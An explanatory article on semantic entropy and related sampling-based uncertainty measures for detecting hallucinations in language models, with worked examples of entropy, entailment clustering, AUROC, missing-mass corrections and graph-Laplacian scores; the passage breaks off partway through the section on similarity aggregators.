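# Semantic uncertainty measures for detecting hallucinations in language models, and how to judge them

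## Sampled answers, entropy and the usual test score

An uncertainty measure is a number computed for one model and one question, and it should be higher when the model's answer deserves less trust. Researchers want such measures because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers can't spot the false ones from the prose. Many measures involve asking the model the same question repeatedly, say ten times, and checking whether the answers agree. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, semantic entropy. The same Oxford group developed it further and tested it on a wider range of models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. Other measures soon followed, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty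 Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen measures, some of which need only a single answer.

### From token probabilities to whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to". The model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The software around the model picks one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

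If the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same question should give the same answer every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will pick "cut" about three times in ten, and the rest of the answer will depend on that choice. This is why one model can give several answers to one question.

Temperature, usually written T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the draw turns into greedy decoding.

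The spread of a model's answers depends partly on the sampling temperature, which the experimenter chooses, and no choice is obviously neutral. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and found that a higher temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate. Their measure worked best at an intermediate temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues measured the spread of ten answers sampled at temperature 1, and did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong.

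The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Programs usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives the logarithm of the same product.

A product of token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, even though every token is equally probable. The common remedy, length normalisation, divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens, so that both answers score the equivalent of 0.9 per token. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes uncertainty does not depend on length, which is only sometimes roughly true. They found little theoretical justification for the assumption in the literature.

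### Entropy, and why counting strings misleads

Shannon entropy turns a set of probabilities into one number for how spread out they are. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the Bank of Canada sentence the three terms come to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.90. Had the model put 0.9 on one word and split the rest evenly, the entropy would have been about 0.4. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and with three outcomes it can go no higher than 1.10, which it reaches when all three are equally likely. Temperature moves it too: the same sentence has an entropy of 0.59 at T = 0.5 and of 1.04 at T = 2.

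The formula works equally well when each outcome is a complete answer instead of a single token. But nobody can list every answer a model might give, so researchers estimate the entropy from a sample. A small sample can miss some answers. If a model would give a rival answer one time in ten, ten draws will miss it about 35% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues nevertheless found that fewer than twenty answers were often enough for a useful measure, and Farquhar and colleagues chose ten.

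A worse problem is deciding which answers count as different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, and a user would be right to worry. Now suppose the answers are "Paris" at 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The entropy over strings is still 0.94, because entropy depends only on the three probabilities, even though the model now puts 0.9 on Paris. Adding together the two answers that mean the same thing leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

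The difficulty affects any measure built directly on token probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes these probabilities as mixing linguistic variation with real uncertainty about meaning. A string-based measure can fail to distinguish a model that knows a fact well and has many ways of phrasing it from a model that is guessing.

### Which errors a spread of answers can reveal

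A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, but researchers use the word loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues would restrict the term to errors stated without any sign of doubt, which excludes "I don't know" and hedged guesses.

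Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations are often guesses, because training and the usual benchmarks reward a model for guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as an exam rewards a student who never leaves a blank. If they are right, many false answers arise when the model's probabilities are spread over several candidate answers, and sampling can reveal that spread.

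Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

A model can also make confident errors, giving the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because its training data contained a common misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and fifteen answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the greedy one. The entropy over meanings is then zero or very close to it, as it would be for a fact the model has right, so no calculation on the spread of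 answers alone can separate the two cases.

These errors also occur in recent models. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on reworded versions of the same questions and found that 5.24% of 23,170 observations were highly consistent and wrong. In more than three quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three rewordings.

Papers differ in what they mean by "confabulation". Kim and colleagues use it for an error that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects, and they use "semantic illusion" for an error that some such change does correct. On their definitions, the sotorasib answer is a semantic illusion and a persistent misconception is a confabulation, which nearly reverses the usage of Farquhar and colleagues. The two usages still overlap, since a model that gives ten different wrong dates confabulates on both. Work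 on uncertainty measures has mostly kept the older sense, that of Farquhar and colleagues. For instance, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated answers.

Sampled answers can vary widely even when nothing is wrong. Statisticians use the term aleatoric uncertainty for spread that comes from the question itself, because several answers are right. A model asked to name a city in France may correctly say Lyon, Lille and Nice in turn. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know. A model asked for the birth year of an obscure engraver may give three different years, of which at most one is correct.

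Entropy is high in both cases, but only the engraver's birth year calls for a warning. Farquhar and colleagues say that their analysis does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One reason not to separate them, Kuhn and colleagues explain, is that estimating the epistemic part is hard and takes a lot of computation, especially for very large models. The omission does little harm on questions with one short right answer, which make up most of the tests.

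### What each kind of access allows

Which measures someone can use depends on their access to the model. A user who sees only the text can ask a question repeatedly, reword it, or ask the model to state its confidence. They can also estimate entropy by counting the answers that share a meaning. If seven of ten answers agree, their meaning gets a probability of 0.7. Farquhar and colleagues used this count-based variant for GPT-4, which did not expose its output probabilities at the time. On other models, it performed about as well as the version that uses those probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further methods that need only text, including some that analyse the model's explanations and some that have several agents work on a question.

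Token probabilities let evaluators weight each sampled answer by how likely the model was to produce it. They also allow evaluators to score a single answer without resampling, which is the main attraction for anyone paying by the token. If a provider withholds them, one workaround is to run the finished answer through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li warn that these probabilities reflect the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the original model's.

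Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it produces each token. A researcher who can read them can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is likely to be wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights or the developer's cooperation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, says that methods using internal signals can give more precise estimates than methods using only text, but are harder to apply to closed systems.

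Some commercial interfaces restrict access to token log-probabilities and sampling settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that token log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user did get some from GPT-5.1. Another thread on the forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores, a change from its predecessor. Users can still sample such a model repeatedly, but only at the level of randomness the provider has set.

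### AUROC

To test an uncertainty measure, researchers usually take a set of questions with known answers, let the model answer them, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones got the higher uncertainty scores. The standard summary is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning: the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A measure that orders answers no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. (The sentence that defines AUROC in *Semantic Uncertainty* has right and wrong the other way round, evidently by a slip.)

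Take five answers and put them in order from most to least certain:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six right-wrong pairs. A pair is in the correct order when the right answer ranks as more certain than the wrong one. The right answers at positions 1 and 2 rank above both wrong answers, which gives four correct pairs. The right answer at position 4 ranks above the wrong one at 5 but below the wrong one at 3, which adds one more. The score is therefore five out of six, or 0.83. If the two answers in a pair rank as equally certain, the pair counts as half a correct pair.

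AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or changing the base of the logarithm in the entropy formula leaves it unchanged. A developer therefore cannot use AUROC to decide where to set the threshold for withholding an answer, or to work out how accurate the remaining answers would be. Researchers use separate rejection metrics for that.

AUROC also averages over every kind of wrong answer. A measure might separate confabulations from right answers with an AUROC of 0.9 but do no better than chance on confident errors. If each kind makes up half of a model's errors, the overall AUROC is 0.7. Another measure might reach the same score by being mediocre on both kinds, and the overall score would not distinguish the two measures. Farquhar and colleagues regard their own results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the errors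 in their test include mistakes that it was never designed to catch.

Researchers are divided over what to measure and how to tell whether a measure is any good. They could measure agreement in meaning between samples, sensitivity to the wording of the question, the probability of a single answer, or some signal in the hidden states. Computing AUROC requires a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the usual automatic marking methods disagree enough to change which measure scores best.

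## Semantic entropy: uncertainty as disagreement in meaning

People who ask a language model a question care what the answer means, and rarely which of several equivalent wordings the model uses. Kuhn and colleagues base their measure on this, arguing that a system can be reliable if it words the same fact differently each time, but not if the fact itself keeps changing.

Most machine learning problems don't involve a gap between wording and meaning. An image classifier, for example, chooses between mutually exclusive classes, so the entropy of its output already measures the relevant uncertainty. Free-text answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, so semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before taking the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues describe it as a kind of consistency check on meaning in which only the random seed varies. It needs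 no labelled examples or further training. However, Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the *Nature* paper that it won't catch consistent mistakes.

### Sorting answers by meaning

The program first samples several answers to the question, usually ten. It then uses entailment to decide which of them mean the same thing. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "The engraver was born in Lyon in 1741" entails "The engraver was born in 1741", but the second doesn't entail the first because it leaves out the place. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other.

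The program attaches the question to each answer before comparing the answers, because their meaning can depend on it. On its own, "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." An entailment model then labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, once in each direction. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which at 1.5 billion parameters is much smaller than most of the models under test. Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models for this task, and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

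The clustering is greedy, meaning the program never revisits a decision. The first answer starts the first cluster. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing cluster and adds it to the first cluster that matches, or starts a new cluster if none does. Comparing with one member per cluster is enough if equivalence is transitive, so that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

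Entailment models' judgments don't always follow that rule, so the order of the answers can affect the clusters. The effect seems small for short trivia answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled five answers per TriviaQA question. For every hundred questions, they found roughly one pair of answers that shared a cluster without entailing each other both ways, and two or three equivalent pairs that were split between clusters.

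Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand to check the entailment model, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Answers that overlap only partly are harder to sort. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the program separated answers giving the year 1998 from answers giving 1 October 1998, which produced a false alarm.

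### From clusters to a number

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the birth year of an obscure engraver and gets ten differently worded answers. Six give 1741, three give 1747 and one gives 1752. If the greedy procedure creates the clusters in that order, it makes 12 pairwise comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

If we count each distinct string separately, each of the ten answers has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), which is the maximum for ten answers. If we group the answers by meaning, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.90 nats. The model does seem unsure of the year, but much less so than the entropy over strings suggests.

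This count-based version is called discrete semantic entropy. With M sampled answers, of which n_c fall in cluster c, it is

DSE = −Σ_c (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M)

The standard version uses the model's own probabilities as well. The probability of a meaning c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

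P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Farquhar and colleagues sum over the sampled answers only. They also length-normalise each answer, which means replacing the product of its N token probabilities with the geometric mean,

exp[(1/N) Σ_i ln P(token_i)]

The geometric mean is no longer the probability of the answer, and the total for a cluster can exceed 1. The last step is therefore to divide each total by the sum over all clusters. In the engraver example, with made-up geometric means, the calculation looks like this:

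| Meaning | Answers | Share by count | Geometric mean of each answer | Cluster total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1741 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| 1747 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 1752 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.07 |

The probability-weighted entropy is 0.82, against 0.90 by counting. In practice the two are often closer. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two sets of cluster probabilities across five models and found them nearly identical on average. The token probabilities helped mainly when the sample happened to include a very rare meaning, which counting weights too heavily.

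The effect of length normalisation depends on the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found a large effect on CoQA, where reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are a word or a short phrase.

The 2023 paper instead estimated the entropy as the plain average of −ln P(c | x) over the clusters, so a cluster with one answer counted as much as a cluster with nine. Kuhn and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but the formula as printed can't be. For two meanings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, both present in the sample, it gives 1.20, while the true entropy is 0.33. The *Nature* formula gives the correct value because it weights each term by the probability of its cluster. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticizes the 2023 paper for lacking a proper theoretical grounding, and derives semantic entropy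 from the theory of uncertainty in classification.

### The question-answering experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They sampled ten answers per question and marked an answer right if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a threshold. For the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It scored higher than string entropy on both datasets, and its lead over length-normalised string entropy grew with the number of samples.

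The ten answers fell into more clusters on average when the model was wrong than when it was right, with 3.89 versus 1.89 on TriviaQA and 1.77 versus 1.27 on CoQA. Counting the clusters and ignoring their sizes gives an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, not far below semantic entropy, but only 0.66 on CoQA.

The *Nature* paper widened the test to six models and five datasets. The models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. The datasets covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and elementary arithmetic problems (SVAMP). Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 test questions from each dataset and asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models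 were right too often with them for a study of confabulation. GPT-4 marked each low-temperature answer against the reference answer, and the researchers checked its marks against human judgement.

They compared semantic entropy with three alternatives. Naive entropy is the entropy of the length-normalised sequence probabilities, without clustering. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when prompted to judge whether its best answer is true. The prompt also includes the model's sampled answers, presented as brainstormed ideas, and up to twenty solved examples. Embedding regression is a small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, that predicts correctness from the model's final hidden state.

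| Measure | Mean AUROC over 30 model–dataset pairs |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. This consistency is better evidence than the average alone, because one easy dataset or one unusual model could not have produced it. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This mismatch is realistic, because users rarely ask the questions that a developer trained on.

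The margin over naive entropy, about 0.10, is the best evidence that clustering helps. However, all six models date from 2023, and the result could be weaker for newer ones because P(True) improved as the models grew. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that P(True) might become more competitive for very capable models on subjects they handle well.

They also measured how accurate the system would be if it declined to answer the most uncertain questions. For each cut-off, they computed the accuracy on the remaining questions, then took the area under the resulting curve. Semantic entropy scored highest on this measure too.

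### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs may agree on some and disagree on others. Resampling the paragraph sentence by sentence doesn't solve this. One sample may describe a person's family where another describes their profession, and the difference comes from the order of the facts rather than from doubt about any of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim back into questions:

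1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the uncertainty score for the claim.

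They included the original claim from the paragraph so that the score depends on it. If the new answers agree with each other but not with the claim, the entropy is still above zero. To compare answers, they used DeBERTa with a looser rule, under which two answers match if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so if more than half the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", they set the uncertainty to its maximum.

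Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only when the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims. The size of semantic entropy's advantage is uncertain because the test included only 45 false claims about 21 people. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires at least 18 new answers for every claim. The researchers identify the question-writing step as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss the obvious point of a claim.

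### Meanings that ten answers miss

Estimates of semantic entropy from small samples are too low on average. If a model spreads its answers evenly over twenty meanings, the true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00. Ten answers can show at most ten meanings, so the count-based estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30. The estimate is also too low on average in simpler cases. With two meanings that have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but the estimate from ten answers averages 0.27.

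The missing mass is the total probability of everything absent from a sample. Ecologists have long faced the same problem when estimating species diversity from small samples, and several of the corrections come from them. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so every correction reduces bias but adds variance.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons, meanings that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of answers. A sample with many singletons has probably missed many other meanings. The engraver example has one singleton in ten answers, so its estimated missing mass is 0.1. The Chao–Shen estimator then shrinks the observed shares by a tenth, to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It also divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in ten answers.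 For 1752 that chance is 0.61, so its term grows the most. These corrections raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

This correction fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated missing mass is then 1 and the formula is undefined. McCabe and colleagues avoid this by estimating the total number of meanings in two ways. The first is the Good–Turing estimate, kn/(n − f₁), where k is the number of observed meanings, n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of meanings that appear only once. It gives 3.3 for the engraver. The second links the answers in a graph, weighted by the entailment model's probabilities, and derives a soft count of groups from the graph's eigenvalues. They use the larger estimate, or the graph-based one if every meaning appears only once, to shrink the shares.

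Since nobody knows the true entropy, they used the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 answers as a reference. Compared with that reference, their estimate from ten answers had the lowest mean squared error for all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. The gain was largest on BioASQ, where the error for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fell from 1.79 to 0.69. On HotpotQA, the same model's error was already small and fell from 0.09 to 0.06. The probability-weighted version was too low by about as much as the count-based one, so using token probabilities doesn't by itself remove the bias.

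The correction can also make the entropy estimate far too high, as it did for three questions where a very rare second meaning appeared among the first ten answers. McCabe and colleagues add that they took the clusters as given. An entailment model that wrongly splits one meaning into two raises the entropy, so the errors in a complete system may partly cancel.

McCabe and Huang estimate the missing mass by starting with a guess and adjusting it. Each guess implies a distribution over seen and unseen meanings, which determines how much mass a sample of ten should miss on average. Their program adjusts the guess until it matches that average. In simulations with ten draws from each of 72 known distributions, this method had the lowest average error whenever there were more categories than draws. Simulations have the advantage that the true entropy is known, but these used standard mathematical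 distributions rather than real model answers.

### Estimators that use the unspent probability

Token probabilities carry information about the missing mass. If two distinct sampled answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, all other possible answers have a combined probability of 0.3. The standard formula discards this information when it rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1, but two recent estimators keep it.

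Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They average the entropy over every possible set of cluster probabilities, weighting each set by how well it fits the sample. The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express beliefs about a set of probabilities, with parameters α + n_c, where α is a small constant chosen in advance. They then exclude any set that gives a meaning less probability than the total probability of its distinct sampled answers.

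The result depends heavily on how many meanings are possible. With the engraver's counts of 6, 3 and 1, α set to 1 and the token probabilities left aside, the expected entropy is 0.91 if only three meanings are possible and 1.35 if six are. Ciosek and colleagues count the meanings that turned up for each of 200 training questions, then average over the possible numbers of meanings, weighting each by how often it occurred. The method therefore needs sample questions from the dataset, but not their correct answers.

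They compared estimators on three models and four datasets, with 100 stored answers for each of 1,000 questions. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the AUROC was as follows:

| Answers sampled | Bayesian estimate | Count-based | Probability-weighted, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.670 | 0.673 |
| 5 | 0.763 | 0.734 | 0.735 |

With a single answer, the older estimates are always zero and can't rank anything. The Bayesian estimate still works because it uses the answer's probability. An answer with probability 0.97 leaves at most 0.03 for all other meanings, while one with probability 0.05 leaves up to 0.95. The method also tracks how uncertain its entropy estimate is. If the estimate is still too uncertain after a few answers, the method samples more, so hard questions get a larger share of the samples. Overall, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as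 many samples as the original method to match its AUROC.

The advantage shrinks with more samples, and it was smaller for Mistral Small, the largest model they tested, with 24 billion parameters. With five answers on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate scored 0.691 for that model and the count-based one 0.688. While preparing the comparison, they fixed two bugs in the code behind the *Nature* paper. One occasionally put identical strings into different clusters. The other left out the probability of the token that ends an answer, so the probabilities of the sampled answers sometimes added up to more than 1.

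Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues treat the leftover probability as ignorance. Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. A model answers "george vi", in two spellings, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". In one scenario these answers have a total probability of 0.8, and in another each is half as likely, so the total is 0.4. After rescaling, the cluster probabilities are the same in both scenarios, and the semantic entropy is 1.55 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), although in the second most of the model's probability lies on unobserved answers.

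Their measure, evidential semantic entropy, divides the leftover probability equally among all the candidate meanings, including one for "anything else". It also divides a vague answer's probability among the meanings the answer could have. "Queen elizabeth" could refer to Elizabeth II or to another Elizabeth, so each gets half. In the first scenario, George VI gets 0.5 from his own cluster and 0.04 from the leftover 0.2, which is split among five candidates. The entropy of the final distribution is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second.

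Forty experiments compared evidential semantic entropy with seven alternatives, covering ten models and four datasets, with five short answers sampled per question. It beat each alternative in significantly more than half of the experiments. The margins were modest. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.817 with ordinary semantic entropy to 0.832. Some of the gain may come from questions on which all the samples agree. One model consistently named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. Semantic entropy was zero both for this question and for one the model answered correctly, but the evidential score was 0.47 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one.

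The method suits only short answers. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so nearly all the probability counts as unseen, regardless of whether the model can answer correctly. Length normalisation can't help, because the normalised values no longer add up to 1, so subtracting them from 1 doesn't give the unseen probability. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

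### Whether a better estimate detects more errors

A more accurate estimate of semantic entropy does not necessarily detect hallucinations better. Raising estimates that were too low leaves the AUROC unchanged unless it also changes how the questions rank by entropy.

The evidence is mixed. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven measures by how well they detected wrong answers, allowing for statistical uncertainty in the ranks. Their corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, ahead of both standard versions of semantic entropy, which came between seventh and eleventh. But their estimate of the number of meanings, which involves no entropy calculation, ranked between first and fourth. Predictive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate outcome, also ranked above both standard versions, at third or fourth. Ranks don't show how large the gaps were, and the models had at most 12 billion parameters.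 Even so, the result conflicts with the clear advantage for clustering in the *Nature* experiments.

A variant of the estimator by McCabe and Huang had the third-highest overall AUROC in their comparison, behind only one other entropy-based method. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a more accurate estimate failing to improve detection. It combines Good–Turing with a graph of the answers, as McCabe and colleagues do, but by a different rule. With five answers per question, its score had a mean AUROC of 0.694 over four datasets, against 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. With ten answers, its estimate of the number of meanings was still more accurate, but uncorrected entropy was the better detector, at 0.705 against 0.694. The paper's table lists discrete semantic entropy separately, at only 0.649 with ten answers, although the text describes it as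 the same calculation as uncorrected entropy. The difference of 0.056 between these two rows, which should match, is larger than any gain from the correction.

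## Graded similarity instead of clusters

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same in meaning or different, but real answers often overlap only partly. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. A model might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another, which are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Clustering either merges them or treats them as no more alike than "Olympia" and "Corinth".

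A single wrong yes-or-no decision can also change the entropy a lot. Suppose all ten answers give 1741 as the engraver's birth year, but the entailment model fails to match one of them because of its wording. The cluster shares become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If nine answers give 1741 and one gives 1747, wrongly matching the 1747 answer to the others lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.

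Long answers make the problem worse, because each is likely to include some detail that the others lack. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B to questions from SQuAD and found a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of clusters. When ten answers fall into ten clusters, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 no matter how similar the answers are, so it can't rank such questions.

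### A comparer and an aggregator

Several research groups have therefore replaced the clusters with degrees of similarity. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write the resulting measures, and semantic entropy too, in one form:

U = F(S)

Here S is a matrix with one row and one column for each sampled answer, and S_ij is the similarity between answers i and j, given the question. A comparer fills in the entries, and an aggregator F reduces the matrix to one number. In discrete semantic entropy, the comparer is an entailment model that outputs yes or no, so S contains only ones and zeros. The aggregator groups the answers into clusters and computes the entropy over the clusters. Measures that use token probabilities also pass them to the aggregator.

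Lin and colleagues tried three ways to measure the similarity of two answers. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of words the answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. It ignores word order and can give a high score to answers that differ only by a "not". The other two measures use probabilities from an entailment model. One is the probability of entailment, and the other is 1 minus the probability of contradiction.

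The entailment version worked best. Lin and colleagues illustrate why with a question about the plague that struck Athens. One model's answers included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These answers neither contradict nor entail each other, so the contradiction version gave a low uncertainty and the entailment version gave a high one.

Building a full matrix takes more computation than greedy clustering because the program has to compare every pair of answers. Once the matrix exists, applying more aggregators takes very little extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) takes advantage of this by combining several aggregators into a single confidence score.

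### Average similarity and eigenvalues

The simplest aggregator is an average. Lin and colleagues first make the matrix symmetric by averaging the two directions, and call the result W. The degree of an answer, D_ii, is the sum of its row in W, so an answer that resembles many others has a high degree. With m answers, the uncertainty score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs:

U_Deg = Σ_i (m − D_ii) / m²

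If two answers have similarity 1 when they give the same year and 0 otherwise, each of the engraver's six answers of 1741 has degree 6, each of the three answers of 1747 has degree 3, and the one answer of 1752 has degree 1. The score is 0.54.

A second aggregator estimates how many meanings there are without sorting the answers. It uses the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

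where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal. The score depends on the eigenvalues of L, written λ₁ to λ_m. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.)

U_EigV = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form clean groups, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group, and its other eigenvalues are all 1. The score then equals the number of groups, which is 3 in the engraver example.

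With graded similarities, the score can fall between whole numbers. Take two answers with similarity s:

1. Each answer has similarity 1 with itself and s with the other, so both degrees are 1 + s.
2. The Laplacian has s/(1 + s) on the diagonal and −s/(1 + s) elsewhere.
3. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2s/(1 + s).
4. The first adds 1 to the score, and the second adds 1 − 2s/(1 + s), which equals (1 − s)/(1 + s).

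The score is therefore 1 + (1 − s)/(1 + s). It is 2 for answers with nothing in common (s = 0), 1.33 at s = 0.5, 1.05 at s = 0.91 and 1 for answers with identical meanings (s = 1). Chen, Da and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) also interpret the score as a continuous count of meanings.

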